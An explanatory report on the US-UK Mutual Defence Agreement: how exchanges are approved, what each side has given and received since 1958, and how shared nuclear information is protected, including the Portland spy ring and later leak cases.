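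Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of Defense submits a proposed military agreement to the president. The president approves it, authorises its signature, and determines in writing that it will promote the common defence and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to them. The president then sends it to Congress for a waiting period.

The 2024 amendment took nearly seven months from recommendation to entry into force. The two Secretaries recommended it in a joint memorandum of 19 April, and Biden made his determination on 16 July. The governments signed the amendment on 25 July, and Biden sent it to Congress four days later with a classified addendum. It took effect on 14 November. In his determination, Biden made the finding about risk twice, once for the amendment and once for the programme outlined in it. The second finding appears to satisfy section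 91 of the Act, which governs transfers of parts and materials and requires the president to approve the programme.

In 1958 Congress set the normal waiting period at sixty days but shortened it to thirty for the Congress then sitting, probably so that the Agreement could take effect before the session ended. The Agreement could thus take effect a month after its signature. Only days in session count, so a long recess lengthens the wait. The next amendment, on weapon parts and nuclear materials, had to lie before Congress for the full sixty days, as Macmillan told the Commons in May 1959 (Hansard).

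Before 1985, the two Houses of Congress could block an agreement during this wait by passing a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. They now need a joint resolution that becomes law. The president, who has just approved the agreement, can veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of each House to override the veto. If Congress does nothing, the agreement takes effect.

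Section 123 is in some ways stricter about civil cooperation than about sharing warhead information. Before the United States can agree to supply another country's power reactors, the State Department must assess the proliferation risk in writing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must give its views. The president must also consult the two foreign affairs committees for thirty days before approving the text, and must keep them informed during negotiations. None of this applies to an agreement on sharing warhead information, although such an agreement also goes to the Armed Services committees. This is probably because Congress wrote most of the civil rules to stop recipients from building nuclear weapons, which Britain already had.

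### Who approves each exchange

Even with the treaty in force, section 144 requires a finding on each "proposed cooperation" and on the Restricted Data that would pass. The law assigns these findings to the president, who could hardly make each one himself. In September 1958 Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Eisenhower a draft order to delegate the task (*Letter to the President from John A. McCone*, 1958). He signed an order to that effect a year later (National Archives, *Executive Order 10841*, 1959).

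Under the current order, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy make the findings jointly. If they cannot agree, each sends a recommendation to the president, who decides. The order also lets them approve individual transfers of parts and materials under section 91, but the president keeps the power to approve the overall programme.

| Clause of the treaty | Who judges necessity | Section of the Act | US department in the lead | Does the president see each finding? |
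|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II A, items 1 to 4: plans, training, enemy capabilities, delivery systems | Both governments | 144b | Defense | Yes, with fifteen days to disapprove |
| Article II A, item 5: military reactors | Both governments | 144c | Energy | Only if the Secretaries disagree |
| Article II B: improving the recipient's warheads | The supplier, after consultation | 144c | Energy | Only if the Secretaries disagree |

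The last column shows, perhaps unexpectedly, that a finding about training data goes to the president, while a finding about how to build a better warhead normally does not. This may be because section 144b allows sharing with any ally that contributes to the common defence, and with bodies such as NATO, so a president has more reason to check who receives the information. Section 144c allows weapon information to go only to a country that meets the substantial progress test.

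Other parts of the American government may also pass Restricted Data to Britain, but they cannot clear it themselves. Under the order for the Central Intelligence Agency, reproduced by the National Archives, the CIA may pass only data that the president, or the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense together, have found to be "transmissible". In 1962 President John F. Kennedy imposed a similar rule on the State Department, which must have each communication authorised first, under procedures that the Commission and the Department of Defense have adopted or approved.

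### Joint working groups

Article VI of the treaty requires information to pass through channels the two governments have agreed on. For warhead science, the best-known channels are the joint working groups, which are standing groups of British and American specialists, each covering one technical subject. In November 2003 a Labour MP, Alan Simpson, asked the Ministry of Defence to list the groups that had met since 1997, and the minister listed seventeen subjects (Hansard, 2003).

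Five of the groups concern physics and computing: nuclear warhead physics, laboratory plasma physics, weapon code development, computational technology, and the simulation of radiation and kinetic effects. Three deal with nuclear, non-nuclear and "energetic" (mainly explosive) materials. Another four cover weapons engineering, electrical components, manufacturing practices and facilities. The rest cover the hardening of aircraft, missiles and space systems; the environments that weapons must survive and the damage they do; methods of assuring safety; the response to warhead accidents; and nuclear counter-terrorism.

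Both countries had stopped nuclear test explosions by 1997, which probably explains why so many groups worked on computer codes and laboratory experiments. Specialists in the counter-terrorism group were exchanging information on threat reduction more than twenty years before the treaty mentioned it, which supports officials' description of the 2024 amendment as catching up with practice. Naval reactors are not among the seventeen subjects, so the two countries presumably exchange that information through separate channels.

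The minister's list does not show how often each group met or how much it exchanged. For the years since, *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024) includes current and past subject areas. It comes from the Nuclear Information Service, a British group that investigates the UK's nuclear weapons programme.

### One request, from Aldermaston and back

Suppose a scientist at Aldermaston is studying how the explosive in a British warhead changes with age. She knows an American laboratory has tested a similar explosive for decades, and she wants to see the results.

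She first has to get her own question cleared, because it will tell the Americans something about a British warhead. This step is inferred from Article II C, which obliges Britain to apply its own internal processes because it is the originating Party for whatever the question reveals. She or a colleague then raises the matter in the working group on energetic materials. The 2003 list confirms that the group existed, but it is an inference, though an easy one, that requests of this kind start there.

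Her American counterpart finds a report that would answer the question, but it contains Restricted Data. The ban on sending it abroad without authority under section 144 is documented, as is the choice between the two paragraphs of Article II. She wants to keep a British warhead working, which points to paragraph B and section 144c. If she had asked whether the explosive could withstand a missile's vibration, paragraph A might have applied. The treaty and the orders don't specify who chooses between the paragraphs in practice, but it is probably the American side, because the choice has consequences under American law.

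The Americans then consult the British about why the report is necessary, as paragraph B requires. Executive Order 10841 requires a joint finding by the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. It seems very unlikely that the two secretaries read a report on old explosives themselves. The order refers to proposed "cooperation" as well as proposed data, which suggests that one finding can cover a whole subject and that officials of the two departments check individual documents against it.

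Those officials may decide that she needs the test results but not the dimensions of the American charge, and remove the pages that give the dimensions. No public rule describes such editing, but it follows from a standard that allows only necessary information to pass. The report then travels through an agreed channel, as Article VI requires. We can only guess whether it goes by courier, over a secure network or with a visiting scientist. Once it arrives, she may use it for the warhead, and the treaty's handling rules apply to every copy.

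If the Americans refuse a request, the British side cannot appeal. British officials can raise the matter again with the working group or at a more senior level, and try to make a more persuasive case for the need, but Articles I and II B leave the decision to the Americans.

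## What has each side given and received?

President Eisenhower authorised the first exchange of design information on 21 August 1958, two days after the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission proposed it. The two countries' weapon designers met in Washington the following week. The exact dates of the meeting are uncertain. *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* (Vance, 1958) gives 27 to 29 August, while *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1958) gives 25 to 27 August.

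The Americans described nine weapons that they had in production or soon would have. For each one, they disclosed the size, weight, shape, yield, amount of special nuclear material, mechanical and electrical design, and method of preventing an accidental nuclear explosion. The British gave matching information about their own weapons. Vance told Eisenhower that they then "went further", describing the general state of their research and what they needed for future weapons. They also described two small fission devices, one of which they had already tested. Volunteering this was probably good tactics, since the Americans would decide what Britain needed.

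A second meeting followed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, from 15 to 17 September. This time the Americans handed over blueprints, material specifications and experimental results for the Mark 28 thermonuclear warhead and several others, including one for the Polaris submarine missile. The British did the same for a high-yield fission bomb already in their stockpile, a thermonuclear bomb weighing 2,200 pounds, and a lighter one they were planning. They also disclosed two "boosted" designs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

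### What the Americans made of British work

In a modern hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission explosion (the first stage) compresses a separate second stage containing fusion fuel. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, a sceptical London Review of Books article on Britain's early claims, uses "hydrogen bomb" only for weapons that work this way. By that standard, Britain had hydrogen bombs by September 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission found that the British had tested such two-stage devices and put their knowledge at about the American level of 1954–55. In another area, which censors deleted from the declassified report, it judged British knowledge equal to or somewhat better than American knowledge in 1956.

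American officials also noticed that the British had apparently made no major effort to make their weapons "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive will not set off a nuclear explosion. The British also seemed unaware that plutonium from fuel that had spent a long time in a power reactor would work in a weapon. The officials thought this knowledge would matter a great deal to Britain's civil programme. Power stations run more efficiently when the fuel stays in longer, and the plutonium in it would be worth more if weapon makers could use it.

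The Commission wanted specific British developments that might improve American weapons, but did not want to adopt any British weapon whole. The deletions make it hard to tell which developments it wanted. The surviving text mentions British work on high explosives and on neutron sources that sit outside the weapon's core and help start the chain reaction.

Within weeks the two governments were sharing more than designs. Britain invited American observers to its September tests at Christmas Island in the Pacific, where two Los Alamos representatives watched a large explosion and received details of the measuring instruments. The Americans invited British observers to Nevada in October. A third meeting, in early October, dealt with test instruments. The Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency sponsored a fourth, where the two sides compared intelligence on Soviet weapons before talks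 with the Soviet Union opened in Geneva.

### Red Snow

In September 1958, Britain decided to adopt the American Mark 28 (W28) and gave up Green Granite, a thermonuclear warhead of its own, because the American design would be ready sooner. Eisenhower's announcement on 22 August of a suspension of American nuclear tests may also have influenced the decision, since Britain might soon have found it difficult to test a new design. After talks in Washington that autumn, Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Defence, told the Commons that much of the time had been spent on the new possibilities for cooperation in weapon design (Hansard, *Washington Talks*).

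The first version of the Mark 28 bomb entered the American stockpile in the same quarter that Britain received the blueprints, according to the Atomic Energy Commission, and production was well behind schedule because of trouble with a newly designed part.

Since the Agreement forbids the transfer of finished weapons, British engineers had to build the warhead themselves. They "anglicised" the design, adapting it for manufacture in Britain. They made their own version of another American weapon's fission first stage and code-named it Peter. Aldermaston made the plutonium and uranium components, as it has for all British warheads, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000). For the air-dropped version, the engineers fitted the warhead into Yellow Sun, a British bomb casing 21 feet long.

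Britain also carried the technical risk, because under Article IV the supplier does not guarantee that its information is accurate, complete or suitable for any particular use. If the British copy had failed because of a mistake in an American drawing, Britain would have had no claim.

The result, called Red Snow, entered service in 1961 and remained until 1972. Its yield was about one megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT, compared with some 400 kilotons for the warhead it replaced in Yellow Sun. Production figures are still secret, but outside estimates are below 150. Britain got a powerful modern warhead years earlier than it could have alone. In return, its designers gave up a weapon that the Americans had just judged respectable.

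### Plutonium for uranium and tritium

In the 1960s and 1970s Britain had plutonium to spare and wanted highly enriched uranium and tritium. Much of the uranium became submarine fuel. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used to boost fission weapons. About half of a stock of tritium decays in twelve years, so a government that relies on it has to keep replacing it.

Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States 5.37 tonnes of plutonium and received 6.7 kilograms of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, according to *Plutonium and Aldermaston*. The governments arranged this in three barters:

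| Barter | Years | British plutonium | Where it came from | What the United States did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960–1969 | 0.5 tonnes | Military reactors | Used some for military purposes before 1964 |
| B | 1964–1969 | 4.1 tonnes | Partly civil power stations | Gave assurances that it put no civil plutonium in weapons |
| C | 1975–1979 | 0.8 tonnes | Military reactors | Put some in weapons |

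The total was larger than Britain's entire military plutonium stockpile in March 1999, which was 3.51 tonnes. The United States and Britain each sent the other a further 0.47 tonnes for purposes that were still classified in 2000. The matching amounts suggest a loan or a swap.

Barter B was the most politically awkward, because British electricity customers had helped to pay for the reactors. The Agreement would have let the United States put this plutonium in weapons, but in 1964 it promised not to. It used plutonium from the barters in civil work such as reactor research and the production of californium, another heavy element. British plants reprocessed civil and military fuel together, so nobody can trace the individual atoms. British officials instead kept each customer's plutonium account in balance. They know how much civil plutonium left the country, but they rely on the American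 assurance about what happened to it afterwards.

Britain received more material by weight than it sent in the barter, but weight is a poor measure of value because a few grams of tritium may matter more to a warhead than a kilogram of uranium. Without agreed prices, nobody can say who got the better bargain. The barter does show that Britain was once a large supplier to the American nuclear programme.

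### The submarine reactor and the Nevada tests

The original Article III, reproduced in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004), was much more one-sided, and its wording stayed in the treaty until 2024. The article allowed an American supplier to sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant, with spare parts and the information needed to design, manufacture and operate it. For ten years Britain could also buy replacement reactor cores and enriched uranium. Britain had to indemnify the United States against any damage the plant caused after leaving American territory. The plant went into HMS Dreadnought, Britain's first nuclear submarine. The article required both countries to share information only on reprocessing the spent fuel.

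Testing was more balanced. Britain carried out 24 underground nuclear tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991, the largest with a yield of 140 kilotons. American staff supported the tests, and the United States received the data. From each explosion, American scientists learned how a design other than their own behaved, which they could not easily have learned in any other way. Britain did not have to find and equip its own underground site, but it had nowhere else to test when the United States stopped testing in 1992, so the British programme ended too.

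In *Nuclear futures*, Butcher, Nassauer and Young (1998) expected the end of nuclear testing to bring the two countries even closer. The number of joint working groups on computer codes and laboratory experiments suggests they were right.

### Today's warheads

Britain's current warheads sit on American Trident missiles, which it obtains under a separate agreement from 1963. The British government describes the warhead as designed and made in Britain, but outside specialists generally believe that it closely resembles the American W76. Both could be true, since the earlier Red Snow warhead was also made in Britain but was based on an American design.

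The same ambiguity applies to its replacement, which is officially separate from the American W93. Yet in 2020 the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, took the unusual step of writing to members of Congress asking them to fund the W93, which he described as critical to the British programme. A delay to the W93 would presumably delay work on the British warhead at Aldermaston too.

The United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons in 2020–2023, according to the most recent figures, from the Nuclear Information Service. That is almost 240 a year, and more than three for each of the 260 warheads allowed by Britain's declared ceiling. Some of the parts may have been for training or experiments, and the count doesn't show how complicated they were or whether British factories could have made them at a higher price. It does show that British warhead work relies on a regular supply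 of American hardware as well as on information.

### What the treaty requires in return

Articles I and II oblige both sides to exchange information, but the duties to transfer materials and equipment are less even. In the current text, *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024), three paragraphs of Article III bis cover transfers from the United States to Britain and one covers transfers the other way.

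The single paragraph on British transfers covers nuclear materials and "equipment", which the treaty defines to include non-nuclear parts of weapons, so Britain could supply such parts to the United States. It leaves the two governments to agree on quantities, timing and terms, as do the paragraphs on American transfers.

Article IX sets more exact terms for inventions. Suppose British engineers use American information on explosives to invent a better detonator, and the British government owns the invention. Britain must assign the US rights to the American government, but keeps a free licence for its own governmental purposes and for mutual defence. Elsewhere Britain can keep its rights, but it must let the American government use the detonator without payment, for similar purposes, anywhere in the world. An American contractor could use a British invention to produce material for sale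 to Britain. If American engineers build on British information, the United States has the same duties towards Britain.

The terms are wider for inventions made before the underlying information becomes available for civil use, if they are mainly useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy. Licences for these inventions cover all purposes, including commercial ones. The recipient government must also obtain enough of the rights to meet its obligations, which could mean getting them from a contractor.

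The text in Butler shows that before 2024 the article covered inventions that used classified information or derived from the submarine plant and other transferred goods. It now covers inventions based on any information that passes under the Agreement, classified or not. Neither government may claim royalties from the other on these inventions, and anyone who wants to patent one that contains protected information must follow agreed procedures.

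Commercial lawyers call this kind of term a grant-back. The money at stake is probably small, since few customers can lawfully buy warhead detonators. The article matters more because it stops a government from having to pay for an improvement that began with its own information. It does not cover inventions made without the other side's information, though these must sometimes be hard to identify in fields where British and American specialists have worked together for decades.

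The agreement's terms on naval propulsion became reciprocal in 2024. Either government may now sell the other reactors, parts and fuel, and share the information needed to build and run them. Whichever country is the recipient waives most claims against the supplier, and Britain no longer has to indemnify the United States. Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence told the International Agreements Committee that the change was "future-proofing" and that there was no current plan to use it. For now, technology still flows mainly from the United States to Britain. Commodore Paul Carter, who works on the submarine partnership with Australia and the United States, told the same committee that the design of Britain's next attack submarine includes American technology.

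### Bases and other unwritten returns

Britain has also given the United States things that the Agreement does not mention, most importantly bases for American forces. In 1960 Macmillan agreed to let American Polaris submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland, and Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain Skybolt, a missile designed to be launched from bombers. Many people in both governments saw the two promises as connected, but no text made either one depend on the other.

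Britain soon learned that this gave it little protection. The American submarines arrived in 1961, and late the next year President Kennedy cancelled Skybolt because the United States no longer needed it. Macmillan had to negotiate for Polaris missiles instead at an emergency meeting. He succeeded, and the base probably helped, but only as a political argument. The Article IX duties, by contrast, are in the treaty, so a later president cannot claim, as happened with the wartime agreements, that he never knew of them.

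Returns that were never written down are also hard to count. Because the bases also helped to defend Britain, it isn't obvious whether they should count as a British contribution. An American who thinks Britain gets too much can exclude them, while a British minister defending the bargain can count them.

### Who gains more?

The best evidence that the exchange favours Britain comes from Pitt-Rashid, a British official who was defending the treaty before the International Agreements Committee and had no reason to exaggerate on this point. In October 2024 Lord Anderson of Swansea asked him whether the exchange had been largely a one-way street. Pitt-Rashid rejected the description, but under further questioning he said that more materials and goods flow into Britain than out of it. He also said that the Agreement had saved Britain a lot of money over the decades, though he could not put a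 figure on it because the savings come from work Britain never had to do. Lord Boateng then asked whether the United States subsidises British nuclear defence. Pitt-Rashid agreed that it does, added that Britain subsidises the American programme to some extent in return, and accepted that the net effect favours Britain.

His evidence for American gains was vaguer. He said that the Americans get "huge value" from Aldermaston's physicists and engineers but, perhaps because of secrecy, gave no example of an American warhead or method that they had improved. The 1958 report is more persuasive, because American officials wrote it in secret for a sceptical congressional committee and had little reason to flatter the British. But it describes a time when Britain was still developing its own hydrogen bombs, before it adopted an American one.

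Figures on visits give some idea of how much knowledge the two sides exchange. In 2002, the British weapons establishment sent 313 people to the United States under the Agreement, and 485 people came the other way, according to parliamentary answers collected in *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004). The British made more trips, 182 against 103, so the Americans must have travelled in larger groups. The American visitors came from the three weapons laboratories, the plants that assemble the warheads, the command that would fire them, and private contractors.

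So many Americans visited Aldermaston that they probably had something to learn there, though some may have come to teach or to check how Britain was protecting American secrets. Aldermaston kept no record of how many days its staff spent on exchanges, so even the British effort cannot be measured properly.

The American government justifies the agreement more on strategic than on scientific grounds. When President George W. Bush sent an earlier amendment to Congress in 2004, he wrote that it was in the American interest to help Britain keep "a credible nuclear force", as Butler reports. On this view, helping Britain itself benefits the United States, because an adversary of NATO has to worry about a second government that could decide to use nuclear weapons. Pitt-Rashid made a similar argument twenty years later.

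Critics of nuclear weapons do not accept this. Chamberlain and colleagues, writing for a research group that opposed the 2004 renewal, denied that the collaboration still benefited either country and called nuclear deterrence "at best an expensive irrelevance" for Britain. They object to the purpose of the exchange, so more British science or more visits to Aldermaston would not answer their objection. Someone who thinks Britain needs the weapons can accept all their evidence of American help and still regard the exchange as a good bargain.

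Whatever each side gains from the exchange, Britain would suffer more if it stopped. The United States would lose a second group of experts and some useful data, but could still make warheads. Britain would have to replace American parts, find other ways to check its designs and perhaps change the new warhead during its development. Pitt-Rashid said only that keeping the weapons without American help would probably cost more and that parts of the work would be more complex. That may understate the difficulty, given Wallace's letter to Congress. British scientists can design and build a warhead, as they proved in 1957 and 1958, but Aldermaston has since organised its work around American help.

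Lord Boateng asked what would happen if an American president objected to the subsidy and wanted a more even exchange. Pitt-Rashid replied that the 2024 amendments would not raise British costs, and that anything further would be a matter for diplomatic negotiation.

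## How is shared information protected?

Once an American warhead report reaches Aldermaston, the United States depends on British vetting, guards and courts to keep it secret. Articles VI to VIII of the Agreement govern how each country must treat the information it receives from the other.

### What the recipient must do

Paragraph A of Article VI requires "full security protection" for classified information, materials and equipment. The recipient must follow applicable national laws and the security arrangements that the two governments have agreed. The laws matter because a treaty between governments cannot by itself impose criminal penalties on individuals who mishandle what is shared.

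The same paragraph sets a minimum standard by barring either government from protecting shared secrets less strictly than the arrangements in force when the Agreement began, on 4 August 1958. The wording is the same in the UK government's 1958 text and the current one, so the minimum has not changed in more than sixty years. It stops a government from dropping a 1958 safeguard to save money, but it is much less useful for safeguards that nobody had thought of yet. Rules from a time of paper, safes and couriers offer little guidance on how to protect a warhead simulation on a computer network. The minimum would also let the two governments tighten their rules and later relax them, as long as they did not fall below the 1958 level.

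The recipient must protect controlled but unclassified information, such as export-controlled technical data, at least as well as the supplier does, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' compiled text. If the United States tightens its handling of such data, Britain has to do the same.

The two countries also mark their secrets differently. In 1958 classified information began at "Confidential" in both. It still does in the United States, but for Britain it now begins at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Under the UK government's 2024 amendment, separate implementing instruments determine how the United States handles papers with this marking, presumably because no American category matches it exactly.

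Information may travel only through channels agreed by the two governments, so even cleared scientists can't share results with each other informally. In 2004 Britain had five people at an Atomic Co-ordinating Office in its Washington embassy, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2004). The minister did not describe their work, but the office's name suggests that they kept track of the exchanges.

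Even after delivery, the country that supplies information may limit how widely the recipient distributes it, specify the categories of people who may see it, and add any other restriction on distribution "as it deems necessary". The United States could, for example, confine a report to explosives specialists at Aldermaston and exclude contractors, without having to justify this to Britain. Since 2024 these powers have covered all information shared under the Agreement, including unclassified information.

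The new Article III in the 2024 amendment lets a supplier send submarine reactor technology to "persons designated by the recipient Party", which could mean private companies. When the International Agreements Committee examined the amendment, Lord Etherton asked whether this created a security problem. Joe Pitt-Rashid did not know and offered to reply later. The supplier's power to restrict distribution at least partly addresses the concern, because it applies to companies too.

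### The third-party rule

Article VII limits what the recipient may pass to other countries and international organisations. A policy paper from about 1948, published by the U.S. State Department, had already required Britain to seek American consent before releasing information of American or joint origin to third countries.

Under the 1958 version, Britain could pass an American secret to a third country only if the United States authorised it or had told Britain that the country already had the same information. The text Butler reproduces shows that by 2004 the governments had made both exceptions stricter and added another for nuclear material. The 2024 amendment mainly widened the range of information the rule covers.

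| | 1958 | Early 2004 | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Classified | Classified, plus two categories of sensitive nuclear information | All information passed under the Agreement |
| Exception by permission | The supplier authorises the transfer | The supplier authorises it and confirms that it has met its own legal requirements for a direct transfer | The same, with regulations as well as laws |
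| Exception for information already shared | The supplier reports that the third country has the information | The supplier reports that it gave the third country the information itself | The same |
| Exception for mixed nuclear material | None | The recipient keeps an equal amount | The same |

Suppose the Aldermaston scientist who asked for American test results on ageing explosives now has the report, and a French colleague who looks after a similar explosive suggests comparing results. She may not show him the American report, but the Agreement does not stop her from discussing her own measurements of a British explosive, because Article VII leaves both governments free to cooperate with other nations in any field of defence. British secrecy rules might still prevent that discussion.

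Under the 1958 wording, Britain would have needed only American permission to give the report to France. Now the United States must also confirm that it has met every requirement of its own law for giving the report to France directly. Because the report contains Restricted Data, the United States would need an agreement with France, under the Atomic Energy Act, covering such data. Without one, even a willing American official could not lawfully approve the transfer. The change prevents France from getting information through Britain that American law does not let the United States give it directly.

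The French scientist might reply that the Americans showed him the same results years ago. Britain would still have to hear this from the United States, because he could be claiming to know the results in order to see them.

A graph that she drew herself from both British and American results is a harder case. Article VII covers information that the supplier "made available" and does not mention conclusions that the recipient draws from it. The rule on publication in Article IX does cover information "derived from" shared data, so a lawyer could argue that the negotiators deliberately left derived information out of Article VII and that the graph counts as British information. But if her colleague can read the American results off the graph, she has passed them on by sharing it. Her superiors would almost certainly ask Washington before letting her do so.

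This must increasingly limit what Britain can discuss with France, because each British project that builds on American data adds a subject that may need American permission. Even so, Pitt-Rashid told the committee that Britain and France collaborate "very closely" on nuclear security.

The governments wrote a separate agreement on naval propulsion for Australia. Commodore Paul Carter told the committee that an earlier agreement with Australia allowed only information to be shared, and that the new one would let Britain send equipment and technology as well. A standing agreement is more practical than case-by-case permission when three countries use American technology in one submarine design.

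### Classification and publication

Article VIII requires the two governments to agree on policies, because these rules would achieve little if one government could declassify what the other still considered secret. The 1958 version covered classification policies, and the governments said they would continue to consult each other on them. The 2024 version covers information security more broadly and applies to all information, materials and equipment transferred under the Agreement. If either government renames its security markings, it must notify the other in writing, and the new names apply to the treaty once both have agreed in writing.

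The original treaty also restricted patents, because a patent application describes an invention in enough detail for others to copy it. If an application contained shared secrets, the applicant had to follow agreed procedures to file it in the other country, and both governments had to issue secrecy orders where necessary.

Since 2024 a similar rule has covered publication in general. If an Aldermaston physicist wants to publish a paper that uses or derives from American information, both governments must first review it under their own procedures. This probably formalises what the laboratories already did. It gives each country's reviewers a say over some of the other's science. Unpublished information about enrichment and reprocessing plants is on the list for review, but the sentence that forbids publication before review leaves it out. This looks like an oversight, and a reviewer could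 still object under national law.

### The Security Annex

The public articles leave out most practical details, such as who may hold a clearance or how strong a vault must be. Some of these are probably in a Security Annex, which neither government appears to have published.

The Security Annex is known mainly from messages to Congress. In the White House's *House Document 108-192* (2004), President George W. Bush wrote that that year's amendment "revises text, principally in the Security Annex", to match then-current policies and practices on personnel and physical security. But the amendment that ministers laid before Parliament, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004), made only one substantive change, replacing "2004" with "2014" throughout Article III bis. Any change to the annex must have been in a document that Parliament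 did not receive with the amendment.

There may also have been little to see. President Bill Clinton's (1994) *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Amendment* had used the same words about the annex at the previous renewal. Bush's staff may have copied the sentence, or the governments may have updated the annex both times. The messages do show that the annex exists and covers people and premises.

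Clinton also mentioned a Supplemental Technical Annex, from which the governments had deleted some completed work on naval reactors. When the Labour MP Llew Smith asked for the technical annex in January 1995, the minister David Davis replied that it was classified and that he had no plans to publish it (Hansard, 1995). The White House's *House Document 118-156* (2024) again mentions personnel security, as one of the practices that the latest amendment was meant to match, but it names neither annex.

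More is known about how the two countries protect ordinary defence secrets. They signed a General Security Agreement on 14 April 1961. It was still classified in March 2000, when a British minister said that both governments would have to agree to its release (Hansard (2000)). Another US–UK agreement, published by the UK Government, applies the 1961 rules and a 1984 annex on industrial security to the storage, handling and transmission of secrets. An American diplomatic note on arms exports, also published by the UK Government, accepts British security clearances for access to classified American defence equipment and data, so in that field the United States lets Britain decide which British employees are trustworthy. The 1961 agreement may be one of the "applicable security arrangements" in Article VI of the Mutual Defence Agreement, but nuclear secrets probably need stricter rules as well,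 since the Mutual Defence Agreement has its own Security Annex.

### No right of inspection

The public treaty gives the supplier no right to inspect the recipient's sites, and it contains no duty to report a leak and no penalty for one. Even for nuclear material, which each government guarantees to control and account for adequately, the other has no stated right to check. If American officials suspected that Aldermaston was careless with their documents, the treaty would entitle them to consultation, and the Security Annex might give them further rights.

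Visits could partly fill the gap, because someone who spends a week in a laboratory notices whether people lock their safes. In the year to March 2004, British staff made 190 visits to American weapons sites under the Agreement. The minister's figures in Hansard were 219 people for Los Alamos, 205 for Sandia, 116 for Livermore, 41 for the Pantex assembly plant and 11 for the Nevada test site. These figures include people who made more than one visit or saw several sites on one trip. Many Americans also visited Aldermaston.

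But these were working visits rather than inspections. The host knows who is coming and decides which rooms they see. "Safety and Security" was one of the subjects of exchange that year, but this may well have meant protecting warheads from accidents and theft, not how either side stored the other's documents. The two governments may also hold formal security reviews under the unpublished arrangements, but no public document in the treaty series shows that they do.

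The supplier's main leverage is its control over future exchanges. A recipient with a poor record of protecting information is more likely to fail the risk test in Article I. Britain depends on a steady supply of American information, so it has a strong reason to be careful. This leverage can't recover documents that have already leaked, and it works only if the Americans find out about lapses.

### The Portland spy ring

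The best-known British security failure after 1958 came to light in January 1961, when police arrested five people for passing naval secrets to the Soviet Union. Two of them, Harry Houghton and Ethel Gee, worked at the Admiralty Underwater Weapons Establishment at Portland, on England's south coast. Their controller was Konon Molody, a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a Canadian businessman called Gordon Lonsdale. Two American communists, Morris and Lona Cohen, handled communications with Moscow from a house in suburban London.

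Houghton had been spying for about ten years. According to MI5's account, *Portland spy ring*, Polish intelligence recruited him while he was a clerk to the naval attaché in Warsaw, and later handed him over to the Russians. Between January and November 1952 alone he supplied 99 secret documents. He later worked at Portland, where Gee, a filing clerk, handled secret papers on underwater warfare. Some of them concerned HMS Dreadnought, the submarine that was to receive the American reactor.

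A court convicted all five in 1961, which proved that British naval secrets were lost, but the loss of American nuclear information has not been proven. Gee had access to papers about Dreadnought, but her establishment developed underwater weapons, so it is more likely to have held papers on the submarine's sonar and torpedoes than on its reactor. The timing also limits what she could have seen, since the Agreement had been in force for less than two and a half years when the police arrested her.

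When MI5 released some of its files, an AFP report in the Phnom Penh Post mentioned a belief that the ring's secrets contributed to a new type of Soviet submarine in that decade. The belief concerns naval secrets in general, so even if it is right, it does not show that any reactor data came from Portland.

The case did not end submarine cooperation. In December 1962, less than two years after the arrests, President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for a new submarine force, and Dreadnought entered service in 1963 with its American reactor. Exchanges on reactors later dwindled while those on warheads continued, but Houghton and Gee's spying need not explain this, because the two governments had intended the reactor sale to let Britain build later plants without further American help. The Americans may still have become more cautious about what they told British submarine engineers,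 which would be hard to detect from outside.

### American cases, and leaks that nobody knows about

The United States has also had security failures. In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including the W76, on which Britain's Trident warhead is probably based. If the allegation is true, China may have learned something about the British warhead from an American leak. But the main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, was never convicted of spying. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to mishandling secret data.

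Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer, sold Restricted Data on the reactors of Virginia-class submarines to an undercover FBI agent he believed was a foreign official. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than nineteen years in prison. The Agreement covers information about submarine reactors, but nothing in the public case suggests that he took British information.

Neither country has publicly confirmed that a spy obtained nuclear information shared under the Agreement, but this is only weak evidence that the protections work. Houghton spied for about a decade before anyone caught him, and a more careful spy might have escaped detection. A government that discovers a leak has good reasons to hide it, both from the enemy and from an ally who might stop sharing. If a Soviet or Chinese weapon had shown signs of a shared design, investigators would have struggled to tell which country the design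 had leaked from, because both had copies.

The lack of publicly known serious leaks is only weak evidence that none has occurred. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that shared information has seriously leaked, and that only one such leak in three would ever become public. Hearing of none should lower the estimate to 40 per cent. American officials know more than the public does, so their continued sharing is somewhat better evidence. But they also have strategic reasons to help Britain, and might have kept sharing despite a leak or two.

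## Who holds the weapons, parts and materials?

The United States may send Britain warhead designs but not warheads. Article V B, unchanged since 1958, bars either government from transferring atomic weapons "under this Agreement". It would not stop the United States from transferring a weapon under some other arrangement, but US law largely prevents this by requiring finished American weapons to stay in American custody except in wartime. The ban does not cover sales of missiles that separate from their warheads, because the treaty does not define such missiles as part of the weapon.

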